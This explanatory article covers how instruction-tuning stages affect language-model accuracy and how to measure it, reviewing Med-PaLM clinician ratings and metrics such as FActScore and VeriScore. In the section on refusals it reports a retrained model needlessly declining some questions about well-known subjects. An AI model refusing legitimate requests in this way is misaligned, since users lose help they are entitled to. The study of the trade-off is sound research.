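# Accuracy losses from instruction tuning, and checking a language model after every tuning stage

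## What tuning changes in a language model, stage by stage

Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a language model to answer requests. It starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Given the beginning of a document, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers collect many tasks phrased as instructions, write or generate an example answer to each, and train the model to reproduce those answers. The tuned model is usually much more useful than the base model, but its answers can also contain more false or inappropriate material. A developer who tunes a model in several rounds therefore has reason to check its accuracy after each one.

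What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into those probabilities. A tuning stage is one round of further training with its own data and objective, and it ends with a saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint. Many developers publish only the last checkpoint. The Allen Institute for AI also publishes the intermediate checkpoints and the training data for its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage in enough detail for an outsider to follow a model through all of them. Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, a chat model with about seven billion weights, is a convenient one to follow.

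### From predicting text to imitating answers

The Olmo 3 base model was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs and similar sources, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and finally on 50 billion tokens that prepared it for long documents. The second batch included some instructions and written-out reasoning, so the base model had already seen examples of requests with answers. Base models still answer direct questions erratically. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which compares Olmo 3 checkpoints across stages, gets usable answers from the base model by placing three worked examples before each question.

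Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next: the model trains on example prompts and learns to reproduce the example answers. Instruction tuning is SFT on many tasks phrased as instructions. For a prompt x and an example answer y of T tokens, training lowers the negative log-likelihood of the answer,

L(θ) = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ), summed over t = 1, …, T,

where θ stands for the weights. For each token of the example, the formula takes the probability that the model gave to exactly that token, after the prompt and the preceding tokens of the example. A token with probability 0.6 adds about 0.5 to the loss; a token with probability 0.001 adds about 6.9. Training then shifts the weights, normally all of them, in the direction that makes the total smaller.

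This formula has no term for whether the answer is true or whether the model could have produced its content before tuning. Suppose an example answer gives the birth year of a minor painter. If the base model can recall the year, the right token already has a high probability and the loss is small. If it can't, the loss is large, and training adjusts the model most for this token. The model can lower the loss by memorizing the year. It can also lower it by becoming more likely to give a specific year wherever one is expected, and this tendency carries over to painters who never appeared in the training data.

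Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stick to What You Know* that SFT in this way rewards plausible answers under uncertainty. To estimate how often this happens, they split the answers in a crowd-written dataset of 3,468 examples into separate claims and asked a four-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base model several questions about each claim. The model consistently recalled 79.4% of the claims that required knowledge. By this measure, it had to imitate about a fifth of the factual content without knowing the facts, though the figure depends on the threshold for "consistently".

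Olmo 3 Instruct went through SFT twice. The first round used long written-out reasoning. The second started from the resulting checkpoint and used 2,152,112 prompts with direct answers, covering chat, mathematics, code, safety and software tool use. Training on reasoning first raised a trial version's average score across ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8. The reasoning checkpoint is also the right baseline for the second round, since a comparison with the original base model would mix the effects of both rounds. The term "base" can be ambiguous, because *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop Olmo 3, counts the reasoning round as part of the "shared base".

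### Preferences and checkable answers

Preference tuning uses pairs. Each prompt comes with two answers, one marked as chosen and one as rejected, and for Olmo 3 Instruct there were 259,922 such prompts. The method was direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss in its standard form is

L(θ) = − log σ( β · [ log( p(y⁺|x; θ) / p(y⁺|x; θ₀) ) − log( p(y⁻|x; θ) / p(y⁻|x; θ₀) ) ] ).

Here y⁺ is the chosen answer, y⁻ the rejected one, θ₀ the weights at the start of the stage, σ the logistic function and β a constant. The loss falls when the chosen answer has gained more probability than the rejected one since the start of the stage. Training on this loss again changes the model's own weights.

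Much therefore depends on how the chosen answer is selected. For many of the pairs, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen answer from a large Qwen 3 model (32 billion weights) and the rejected answer from a very small one (0.6 billion). For others, a GPT model judged answers from several models. Neither procedure marks individual claims as true or false, and *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) describes standard DPO in general as lacking factuality supervision. Because a pair ranks whole answers, training can make a false detail in a chosen answer more probable along with the rest of the answer. Chosen answers also tend to be longer, and models learn to write longer answers from them, so the Olmo team limited the length difference to 100 tokens in its chat pairs.

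This does not make preference tuning harmful on balance. A trial version of the Olmo reasoning model had a benchmark average of 70.3, which fell to 64.5 after more SFT on the chosen answers but rose to 72.9 after DPO on the same answers, each paired with a worse one. Most of those benchmarks test mathematics, code and reasoning, so the average is weak evidence of whether the facts in a long answer are correct.

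The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tülu 3* (2024), the report on an earlier model family from the same institute, introduced the name, and Olmo 3 follows its recipe of SFT, DPO and RLVR. In this stage the model writes a group of answers to each prompt instead of imitating examples. A program scores the answers by comparing a mathematical result with the reference, running code against tests, or checking that the answer obeys constraints in the prompt. Training raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers that of the others. If two of eight answers are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct ones get a weight of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight score the same, every weight is zero and the group has no effect.

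The reward depends only on what the program checks, so a correct final number earns full marks even if the explanation contains a false statement. Of the 171,950 prompts in this stage, 49,950 (29%) were general chat. Another language model scored those answers between 0 and 1, so their rewards were not strictly verifiable.

### The customer's own fine-tuning

A company that adopts a finished model often adds one more stage with its own examples, such as support answers written in the company's tone. This stage usually uses the same loss as supervised fine-tuning, on far less data. The company can train all the weights, which is called full fine-tuning, or use a method such as low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA keeps the large weight matrices fixed, adds to each the product of two thin matrices, and trains only the thin ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and thin matrices of width 8, LoRA trains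 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning affects the model's output as well as the cost. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama 2 models with each method and compared their token probabilities with those of the base models. After LoRA, the probabilities differed mainly in the first 5% of each sentence, and the rest was close to how the base model would have continued it. Full fine-tuning changed the probabilities more, and throughout the sentence. These experiments started from base models, but customers usually start from a checkpoint that has already been through several tuning stages, so the pattern may not transfer exactly.

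### Tuning a prompt and leaving the model alone

A customer can also leave the model's weights unchanged and change what the model receives before the question. The simplest way is to write a prompt by hand, with instructions and perhaps a few worked examples. Each token of that prompt enters the model as an embedding, a vector of e numbers, and the writer can use only the vectors that belong to the existing vocabulary. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) removed that restriction in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. Prompt tuning puts p adjustable vectors, called a soft prompt, before the input and learns their values from examples. For a question of n tokens, the model receives a matrix of p + n rows and e columns, and training can change only the first p rows.

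Instruction prompt tuning keeps a written prompt as well. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, introduced it for the medical model Med-PaLM. One soft prompt serves all the tasks; behind it comes the written prompt for the task at hand, and then the question. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Collect training examples from several tasks, each with its own written instructions.
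2. Freeze the model, so that none of its weights can change.
3. Create a matrix of p rows and e columns and fill it with random numbers.
4. Place the matrix before the embedded written prompt and question.
5. Compute the negative log-likelihood of the example answer, exactly as in SFT, and adjust only the numbers in the matrix to lower it. Repeat over the examples.

Prompt tuning trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning. The largest model that Lester and colleagues used has 11 billion weights, while a soft prompt of five vectors for it has 20,480 numbers. With that model, prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks, but with smaller models it fell short. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to such methods, also reports that prompt tuning matches full fine-tuning at about ten billion weights, and adds that a soft prompt somewhat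 increases the computation needed to run the model. SuperGLUE mostly calls for short answers, so matching full fine-tuning on it is not evidence about the accuracy of long ones.

A soft prompt cannot be checked for mistakes by reading it, as a handwritten prompt can, because its vectors need not correspond to any words. Lester and colleagues could make little sense of the ones they had learned. A soft prompt is easy to undo, because deleting the matrix restores the earlier model. Accuracy can still change even though the model's weights are frozen, because the training loss is the same as in SFT and a soft prompt can steer the model toward a length or level of detail that the model's stored knowledge does not support.

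### How an answer can get worse

Suppose a user asks what to do about a small burn from a hot pan. Before a tuning stage, the model answers, "Cool it under running water." Afterwards, it answers, "Cool it under cool running water for 20 minutes, take off any rings nearby and cover it loosely with cling film. See a doctor if it is bigger than your hand. A little butter will help the skin heal." The second answer is more complete, and most readers would probably prefer it, but it adds bad advice. Butter does not help a burn, and first-aid guidance warns against it.

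The claim about butter is a failure of factuality, meaning that it disagrees with facts about the world. Inappropriate content is a broader category, since an advertisement for a burn cream or two paragraphs on skin grafts could be entirely true and still not belong in the answer. Singhal and colleagues asked their clinicians a single question that covered both, whether the answer contained anything it should not. Readers therefore cannot tell from a change in that rating alone which of the two has changed.

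A short answer about treating a burn can leave out how long to cool it and when to see a doctor. Singhal and colleagues rated such omissions separately and asked whether the missing information mattered much or little. Tuning a model to give fuller answers can make them less accurate. Ghosh and colleagues show answers that begin correctly and then add invented details. They suspect that the models were copying the long, thorough style of their training examples.

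Faithfulness is agreement with the text or instructions in the prompt, and it can differ from factuality. If the user had pasted in a leaflet that recommends ten minutes of cooling and asked what the leaflet advises, "20 minutes" would be unfaithful, even if it is sound first aid. If the leaflet recommended butter, a faithful summary would repeat a falsehood. What a rater must compare the answer with depends on whether the rater is judging faithfulness or factuality. One of the test sets in the Med-PaLM study supplies a research abstract with each question, and the model is supposed to draw its answer from the abstract. Others supply only the question, so the model has to rely on what it has stored.

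Calibration is the match between a model's confidence, stated or computed, and how often it is right. It can get worse even when the share of correct answers stays the same. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), a preprint, therefore counts confident errors separately. In the Tülu 3 series, they rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after SFT. The answers averaged about three tokens, so length did not distort the comparison, but the test does not show what happens in full paragraphs.

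Finally, the model may decline to answer. This is often better than guessing at an obscure fact, but it would be needless for the burn question. Becker and colleagues saw both useful and needless refusals after they trained a model on answers rewritten to keep only claims that the base model could recall. Of 500 requests for short biographies, the retrained model refused 252, while a model given ordinary SFT refused 4. The share of supported claims in the remaining answers rose from 36.0% to 56.2%, but the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Nearly all the refusals concerned subjects on which the ordinary model had invented facts. On another test set, the retrained model also refused some questions about well-known subjects.

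## The Med-PaLM study: more complete answers, slightly more incorrect content

A tuning stage can improve answers in most respects and still appear to make them worse in one. The best-known example is the Med-PaLM study by Singhal and colleagues at Google, released as a preprint in December 2022 and published in *Nature* in July 2023. Clinicians rated the model's long answers before and after a single stage of medical tuning, judging incorrect content, missing content and possible harm separately. After tuning, far fewer answers left out something important, but slightly more contained incorrect content.

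### Two tuning stages, from PaLM to Med-PaLM

The study started with PaLM, a base model with 540 billion weights that Google had trained on 780 billion tokens of web pages, books, code and conversations. Instruction tuning on a large collection of general tasks turned it into Flan-PaLM. This first stage raised medical exam scores at every model size that Singhal and colleagues tried. For the largest model, accuracy rose from 58.9% to 60.3% on MedQA, which has questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and from 54.5% to 56.5% on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian entrance exams. On PubMedQA, where the model reads a research abstract and answers yes, no or maybe, accuracy rose from 55.0% to 79.0%.

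Flan-PaLM's gain of 24 points on PubMedQA probably came from doing the task as asked rather than from new medical knowledge. Each question comes with the abstract that answers it, and the untuned PaLM scored no better with 540 billion weights than with 62 billion.

Its long answers to questions from the public were much weaker than its exam results. The team therefore added a second stage, instruction prompt tuning, which trains a soft prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Five clinicians in the United States and Britain wrote example answers to questions sampled from three collections: common health searches, questions sent to the US National Library of Medicine, and questions about medicines. They then discarded examples they thought would make poor training data, generally because they could not write an ideal answer, for instance when the answer was medically unknown. This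 left 65 examples. The filter kept doubtful material out of the training data, but it also left few examples, if any, of how to handle a question without a good answer.

The soft prompt had 100 vectors of 18,432 numbers each, so training adjusted 1.84 million numbers and left the model's own 540 billion fixed. Training ran for 200 steps with 32 examples per step, so the model went through the 65 examples almost a hundred times. The team tried several training settings and asked a clinician to rank the resulting answers to a few held-out questions. The checkpoint with the best answers became Med-PaLM. Singhal and colleagues preferred this to an automatic score because the likelihood of a reference answer may be a poor measure of the quality of what a model writes. The choice therefore depended on one clinician's preferences, and if that clinician liked thorough answers, it favored a checkpoint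 that wrote them.

### What the clinicians found

The test used 140 questions that were not among the training examples. A hundred were common searches, such as "How serious is atrial fibrillation?", and the other two collections supplied 20 each. One panel of clinicians wrote reference answers. A different panel, nine clinicians in the United States, Britain and India, rated the answers from Flan-PaLM, Med-PaLM and the first panel without knowing which was which. Each answer got one rating from one clinician. The main results, as percentages of answers, were:

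| Clinicians' rating | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1 | 18.7 | 1.4 |
| … of great clinical significance | 8.3 | 10.7 | 0 |
| Omission of important information | 47.6 | 15.3 | 11.1 |
| … of great clinical significance | 19.6 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| Agreement with scientific consensus | 61.9 | 92.6 | 92.9 |
| Possible harm | 29.7 | 5.9 | 5.7 |

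These are the *Nature* figures; the preprint put possible harm at 5.8% for Med-PaLM and 6.5% for clinicians.

The rise in incorrect or inappropriate content amounts to three or four answers out of 140, which is within sampling noise. Singhal and colleagues wrote only that tuning "seemed to degrade performance" here. Most of the rise was in content that the raters considered clinically important, while the share of answers with minor problems went from 7.7% to 8.1%. It is safer to conclude from this row that tuning did not bring Med-PaLM closer to the clinicians, even though it nearly closed the gap on consensus and harm. Med-PaLM's answers were still about 13 times as likely as clinicians' answers to contain incorrect or inappropriate content.

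The falls in omissions and possible harm are both far too large to be noise. The share of answers that raters thought could lead to death or severe injury fell from 11.0% to 1.7%. Fewer omissions may account for some of this, since leaving out a warning can hurt a patient as much as a false statement can. However, the harm ratings are subjective estimates, and nobody observed patients acting on the answers. Five raters without medical training called 80.3% of Med-PaLM's answers helpful, compared with 60.6% of Flan-PaLM's.

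Other ratings in the same study suggest that the answers became more accurate. The clinicians found signs of incorrectly recalled medical facts in 16.9% of answers, down from 23.1%. Signs of incorrect reasoning fell from 14.3% to 10.1%, and signs of a misread question fell from 9.2% to 5.0%. These differences are also modest for 140 answers with one rating each, but all three are improvements, while incorrect or inappropriate content increased.

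Two of the ratings are hard to reconcile. An answer that states a wrongly recalled fact contains incorrect content, so the share with incorrect content should be at least as large as the share with incorrect recall. But raters found incorrect content in 16.1% of Flan-PaLM's answers and incorrect recall in 23.1%. They evidently did not count every case of incorrect recall as incorrect content. Perhaps some of them used the incorrect-content question mainly to flag material that was out of place. A team using a similar form would do better to ask separately whether an answer contains anything false and whether it contains anything irrelevant.

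Exam accuracy barely changed. On MedQA, Med-PaLM scored 67.1% and Flan-PaLM 67.6%, a difference of about six questions out of 1,273. Both scores used self-consistency, in which the model works through each question several times and its most frequent answer counts. Without this procedure, Flan-PaLM scored 60.3%, so the procedure affected the score far more than the tuning stage did. Singhal and colleagues conclude that instruction prompt tuning left the model's clinical knowledge largely intact, which is plausible because the weights were frozen. But a developer who checked only the exam score would have missed both the large fall in omissions and any change in false content.

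### Do longer answers explain it?

Singhal and colleagues offer an explanation for the two opposite results. Tuning may have taught the model to write more detailed answers, which leave out less but give it more opportunities to go wrong. Suppose that an answer makes n separate claims and that each is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The chance that the answer contains at least one error is

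P = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer with 17 claims has a 15.7% chance of containing an error, and an answer with 21 claims has a 19.0% chance. Four extra claims are enough to produce a difference like the one between Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM, even if the error rate per claim stays the same.

The chance would also be 19.0% if the answers stayed at 17 claims and the error rate rose to 1.23%, or if they grew to 30 claims and the error rate fell to 0.7%. Tuning has made the model less accurate in the first case and more accurate in the second, so the share of answers with at least one error doesn't show whether tuning improved accuracy.

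To settle whether length explains the difference, someone would have to split both models' answers into separate claims, have clinicians mark each claim as correct, false or irrelevant, and compare the rates. If the share of false claims stayed the same while the number of claims rose, length would explain the increase in incorrect content. A simpler test would be to ask both models for answers of equal length and see whether the difference disappears. Singhal and colleagues do not report either test.

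*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023), the preprint on Med-PaLM's successor, gives a mean length of 597 characters for Med-PaLM's answers to the 140 questions and 343 for the clinicians' answers, but no figure for Flan-PaLM. Med-PaLM's answers were probably longer than Flan-PaLM's, since they left out much less, but these figures do not establish that.

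Length cannot explain most of the gap between Med-PaLM and the clinicians. If Med-PaLM's answers had 21 claims, answers as short as the clinicians' would have about 12. At an error rate of 1% per claim, 11.4% of these shorter answers would still contain an error, but the raters found incorrect or inappropriate content in only 1.4% of the clinicians' answers. The clinicians' answers also omitted less than Med-PaLM's in little more than half the space, so a good answer to these questions evidently did not have to be long.

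The fall in incorrect recall also fits poorly with the idea that longer answers explain the increase in incorrect content. Longer answers should contain more wrongly recalled facts, yet fewer of Med-PaLM's answers showed any. If its answers really were longer, its recall must have become more reliable per claim. The extra content that the raters objected to might then have been mostly irrelevant rather than false, or the increase might be due to chance. Added length remains a reasonable guess, but the study supports it only indirectly.

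### Med-PaLM 2: longer answers without more errors

Within months, Google followed Med-PaLM with Med-PaLM 2. It started from a newer base model, PaLM 2, and fine-tuned the model itself instead of a soft prompt. The training data combined 193,000 exam questions with only 64 long answers to consumer questions, but the team repeated those 64 until they made up a quarter of the mixture. Since the base model and the tuning method both changed, comparing Med-PaLM 2 with Med-PaLM does not isolate the effect of a tuning stage. Singhal and colleagues do not compare PaLM 2's long answers before and after medical tuning.

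The comparison is still useful for the length explanation, because Med-PaLM 2 writes even longer answers than Med-PaLM. Its answers to the 140 questions averaged 851 characters, 43% more than Med-PaLM's. Raters assessed each answer by itself for inaccurate or irrelevant information. For about 1,060 questions, they also saw two answers side by side and chose the one with more content that it should not contain. The brackets in the table show 95% confidence intervals.

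| Test | Med-PaLM 2 | Compared with | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 consumer questions, rated singly | 10.0% (7.4–12.9) | Med-PaLM: 18.6% (12.1–25.0) | 0.066 |
| Same questions | 10.0% (7.4–12.9) | Physicians: 2.9% (0.7–5.7) | 0.076 |
| 240 adversarial questions, rated singly | 15.3% (12.6–18.4) | Med-PaLM: 34.9% (31.0–38.8) | < 0.001 |
| Side by side | 18.4% (16.1–20.8) | Med-PaLM: 21.5% (19.1–24.0) | 0.122 |
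| Side by side | 26.6% (24.0–29.2) | Physicians: 14.1% (12.0–16.2) | < 0.001 |

The team wrote the adversarial questions to provoke harmful or biased answers. On these, Med-PaLM 2's answers were 74% longer than Med-PaLM's, but less than half as many contained inaccurate or irrelevant information. On the ordinary questions, there is only weak evidence that Med-PaLM 2 did better and no sign that it did worse. Under the earlier assumptions, an increase from 21 to 30 claims at the same error rate would have raised the share of answers with an error from 19% to 26%, but the observed share was 10%. Better recall or reasoning can therefore outweigh the added risk of error in longer answers.

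In one published example, Med-PaLM was asked for the best cure for typhoid and replied in a single sentence that there is no cure but that antibiotics can treat the disease. Med-PaLM 2 wrote a long paragraph on fluids, rest, the choice of antibiotic and the need to finish the course. The rater found more inaccurate or irrelevant content in the short answer.

Compared with physicians' answers, Med-PaLM 2's were again rated more complete but worse on incorrect content. In the side-by-side test, raters preferred Med-PaLM 2 on eight of nine criteria, including consensus, reasoning and likelihood of harm, and preferred the physicians only on inaccurate or irrelevant content. They judged that the physician's answer omitted more in 64.0% of cases and Med-PaLM 2's in 6.3%. The physicians' answers were less than half as long, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed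 to the model's good ratings on the other eight criteria.

On the 140 questions also used in the original Med-PaLM study, the preprint reported significant advantages over Med-PaLM on three criteria, one of them incorrect recall. *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Nature Medicine*, adds a correction for the number of comparisons, after which no difference is significant. It also describes the analysis as largely underpowered.

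The second study also measured agreement between raters, which the first could not do because each answer had only one rating. Three physicians rated each of Med-PaLM 2's answers. Their agreement was very good on ten of the twelve rating questions and lower, but still good, on the two that asked whether an answer misses important content and whether it contains unnecessary information. Those two ratings correspond to the trade-off the Med-PaLM study is known for.

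### Other medical models, before and after tuning

Later medical models give mixed results, which depend heavily on the kind of test. Gains are clearest on tasks with short answers that a program can check. *Tug of Watts* (2026), a study of energy use and accuracy, compares Qwen 3 models before and after medical fine-tuning, using the same family of exam questions that Google used. Most scores improved, and the larger models gained most. The average for the model with 14 billion weights rose from 74.73% to 81.03%. The models had less room to improve on PubMedQA, where they were already strong, than on the harder exams.

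Instruction tuning can also help with narrow clerical work. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) tests whether a model can assign the standard diagnostic codes to German descriptions of tumors. Tuning substantially improved the coding, with most of the gain coming during the first pass through the training data, and smaller models caught up somewhat with larger ones. A base model is unlikely to have learned exactly how a hospital wants its codes written, so it can learn much from examples, and every example has a definite right answer.

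Results are worse when the test differs from the training material. *Med-CMR* (2025) tests medical models that read images as well as text. On multiple-choice questions, all the medically tuned models did worse than the general-purpose models they started from. They often followed the right line of diagnosis but overlooked a subtle detail in the image. On open-ended questions the gap narrowed, and some medical models did better than their starting models, often with richer medical language. As with Med-PaLM, the question format affects whether tuning appears to help or hurt.

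Medical tuning does not always improve a model's handling of medical vocabulary. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compares UltraMedical, a medically tuned model, with its general-purpose counterpart from the Llama 3.1 family. UltraMedical did worse on both tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about specialist terms. An analysis of the model's internal components suggested that tuning had given too much influence to those that respond to jargon, rather than reorganizing the model's knowledge. The comparison covers only one pair of models with eight billion weights, so it shows that such a loss can happen but gives little indication of how common it is.

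*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest comparison, testing ten medical language models against the models they were built from on 22 sets of questions with fixed answer options. On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model was significantly better in 26.7% of comparisons, significantly worse in 56.7%, and statistically tied in the rest. An earlier version with seven models, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), found wins in 12.1% of cases and losses in 38.2% on exam-style medical questions.

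These figures do not isolate the effect of instruction tuning. Developers trained five of the ten models on medical research articles, in some cases along with other material, and three mainly on medical questions and instructions. The developers of the other two had not disclosed their data. Several of the starting models, such as Llama 3 Instruct, were already instruction-tuned. After Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned both models in each pair on the exam questions themselves, the medical models had a small advantage of 1.6% in average accuracy on medical knowledge, but no significant gain on clinical notes. All ten models date from 2023 and 2024, and a training stage that adds little to one starting model may add more to another.

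The developers of these models had usually claimed improvements, and Jeong and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to how the developers compared models. Some had never tested the medical model against its own starting model, and none had tested whether the gain was statistically significant. Jeong and colleagues chose the best prompt format and worked examples for each model separately, using questions that were not part of the final test. When they instead gave every model the same prompt and left out the significance tests, medical training looked more beneficial than it was. A prompt that suits the tuned model can make its starting model look weaker than it is, which inflates the apparent gain from tuning.

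## Measuring accuracy before tuning starts

To find out whether a tuning stage has made a model less accurate, a developer has to give the same tests to the checkpoints from before and after that stage. These tests are best written before tuning starts, because someone who has read the tuned model's answers will tend to test for the faults they noticed and overlook others. One overall score is not enough, since a fall in omissions could hide a rise in false content. A reasonable set combines short factual questions, questions that need long answers, questions about a supplied text, and questions the model should decline. Experts then rate a sample of the long answers.

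### Short questions with one right answer

Short factual questions are easy to grade because the grader only has to compare each answer with a reference. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 such questions selected from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 that OpenAI released in 2024. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes another 2,104, with answers that appear in Wikipedia. Both sets test what a model has stored, so the developer has to switch off web search, which lets models answer SimpleQA Verified almost perfectly.

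An answer can be correct, incorrect or not attempted, which gives three figures to record:

- accuracy = correct answers / all questions
- attempted accuracy = correct answers / (correct + incorrect answers)
- refusal rate = questions not attempted / all questions

Accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted questions can rank models differently. On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-4o answered 34.4% of all questions correctly and Claude Opus 4 only 19.2%. But Claude Opus 4 declined 64.5% of the questions and was right in 54.1% of its attempts, while GPT-4o declined 3.0% and was right in 35.5%. A tuning stage that makes a model more cautious can likewise lower its accuracy on all questions while raising its accuracy on the ones it attempts. If only the first were measured, the drop would look like a loss of knowledge.

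The original SimpleQA had some wrong reference answers and many near-duplicates, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Its grading rule for numbers was also too strict. One model said that 8,333 UN Volunteers had served in 2019, but the reference was 8,282, so the answer counted as wrong. Haas and colleagues added an accepted range to numeric references. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score, the harmonic mean of its accuracy on all questions and its accuracy on those it attempted, from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. A developer who corrected the references between two stages could easily mistake the gain for an effect of tuning.

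Both sets are deliberately hard. Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that none of five open-weight models had answered correctly, and on SimpleQA Verified the small models GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite each scored 10.2%. A score that starts at 10% has little room to fall, so the developer of a small model should add easier questions. These should include some that the untuned model got wrong, because the score on questions it got right can only stay the same or fall.

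### What multiple-choice scores leave out

Multiple-choice tests take even less effort to run, and medical developers rely on them heavily. These tests can reveal a large loss of knowledge, but little about what a model writes. The model only has to pick the right answer from a list and give its letter, so the tests can't show whether it would omit a warning or add a false detail in a written answer.

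Hong, Gema and colleagues (2024), in *The Hallucinations Leaderboard*, tested 20 models on 15 tasks and found them better at judging whether a statement was true than at giving true answers themselves. The number of answer options also affects scores. Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% on MedQA with four options and 62.0% on a harder version with five.

Flan-PaLM also answered 83.8% of a set of professional medicine questions correctly, although its written answers were much weaker. Med-PaLM's exam score barely changed, while its written answers changed a great deal. Multiple-choice questions are therefore worth keeping as a quick check, but they can't replace reading long answers.

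### Long answers, claim by claim

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single grade for the whole answer loses most of the information. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had people split biographies written by language models into short claims, each with one piece of information, and check every claim against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies averaged 34.7 claims. The work cost about $4 per biography, so the team also built an automatic version, in which a language model splits the answer, a search finds relevant passages, and a language model decides whether the passages support each claim.

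Suppose the answer to question i contains Nᵢ checked claims, and the evidence supports Sᵢ of them. The model answers A of the Q questions and refuses R. The sums below run over the answered questions.

Supported-claim rate = Σ Sᵢ / Σ Nᵢ

FActScore, original version = (1/A) · Σ (Sᵢ / Nᵢ)

FActScore with refusals counted as fully supported = (1/Q) · [ R + Σ (Sᵢ / Nᵢ) ]

The supported-claim rate weights every claim equally, so long answers count for more, whereas FActScore weights every answer equally. Becker and colleagues use the version of FActScore that counts a refusal as a perfect answer. On the biographies described earlier, their retrained model scored 76.4%, against 34.1% for ordinary SFT, but 50.4 of those 76.4 points came from its refusals of 252 of the 500 requests.

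Claim checking works best on biographies, which consist almost entirely of checkable statements. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adapted it to other kinds of text. Their method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, meaning descriptions of a single event or state with enough detail to identify what they are about. It ignores opinions, advice and fiction, and looks for evidence through Google Search. It also lowers the score of an answer that contains too few supported claims. For one answer with N claims, S of them supported,

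P = S / N, R_K = min(S / K, 1), F1@K = 2 · P · R_K / (P + R_K),

and F1@K is zero if S is zero. VeriScore is the average over all answers. K is the number of supported claims needed for full marks on coverage; Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they compare. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a quicker method built on VeriScore, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore itself with GPT-5 as the judge, but takes the median of supported claims as K. A developer should compute K once, from the untuned model's answers, and keep that number. Otherwise, each new checkpoint changes the standard for all the others.

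A small example shows how much the treatment of refusals matters. Before tuning, a model answers five questions on familiar subjects and five on obscure ones, making ten claims in each answer. Eight of the ten claims are true in each familiar answer, but only three in each obscure one. After tuning, the model refuses all the obscure questions and one familiar question. It answers the other four with ten claims each, and seven of the ten are true. Assume that the checker makes no mistakes and that K is 10.

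| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 10 | 4 |
| True claims | 55 | 28 |
| False claims | 45 | 12 |
| Supported-claim rate | 55% | 70% |
| FActScore, original version | 55% | 70% |
| FActScore, refusals fully supported | 55% | 88% |
| VeriScore | 55% | 28% |

FActScore rises to 88% although the model's answers contain about half as many true facts and have become less reliable on the familiar subjects. VeriScore falls by almost half because a refusal scores zero, the same as an answer in which every claim is false. Neither score describes the change well. The model's answers contain far fewer falsehoods, which is a gain, but on the four questions it answered both times, the supported-claim rate fell from 80% to 70%. A developer should therefore record the numbers of true claims, false claims and refusals, and compare supported-claim rates on the questions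 both checkpoints answered.

It also helps to record the number of words and claims in each answer, because a model that writes more can have a lower supported-claim rate without having lost any knowledge. Min and colleagues found that claims near the end of a biography were much less accurate than those near the beginning, for all three systems they studied. They suggest that models put well-known facts such as nationality and profession first, and that early errors lead to later ones. To account for differences in length, the developer can compare, for instance, only the first ten claims in each answer.

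*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, lists the assumptions behind the score: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. The second assumption is a poor one in medicine. In the burn answer, a wrong number of minutes would count as much as the advice to use butter. VeriScore leaves out advice, so it might never check an instruction to put butter on the burn. Song and colleagues found that a model's score on biographies did not necessarily predict its score on other long answers, so at least some test questions should come from the subject the model will be used for.

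### Refusals and confidence

Some questions have no right answer, and a model should say so. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, collected such questions in UnknownBench, which Becker and colleagues still used in 2026. Some ask about invented animals, foods or medicines, some assume something false about real people or things, and others are ordinary questions in which an invented word replaces a noun. Each group comes with answerable questions for comparison. If a "correct refusal" is a refusal of an unanswerable question,

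refusal precision = correct refusals / all refusals,

refusal recall = correct refusals / all unanswerable questions.

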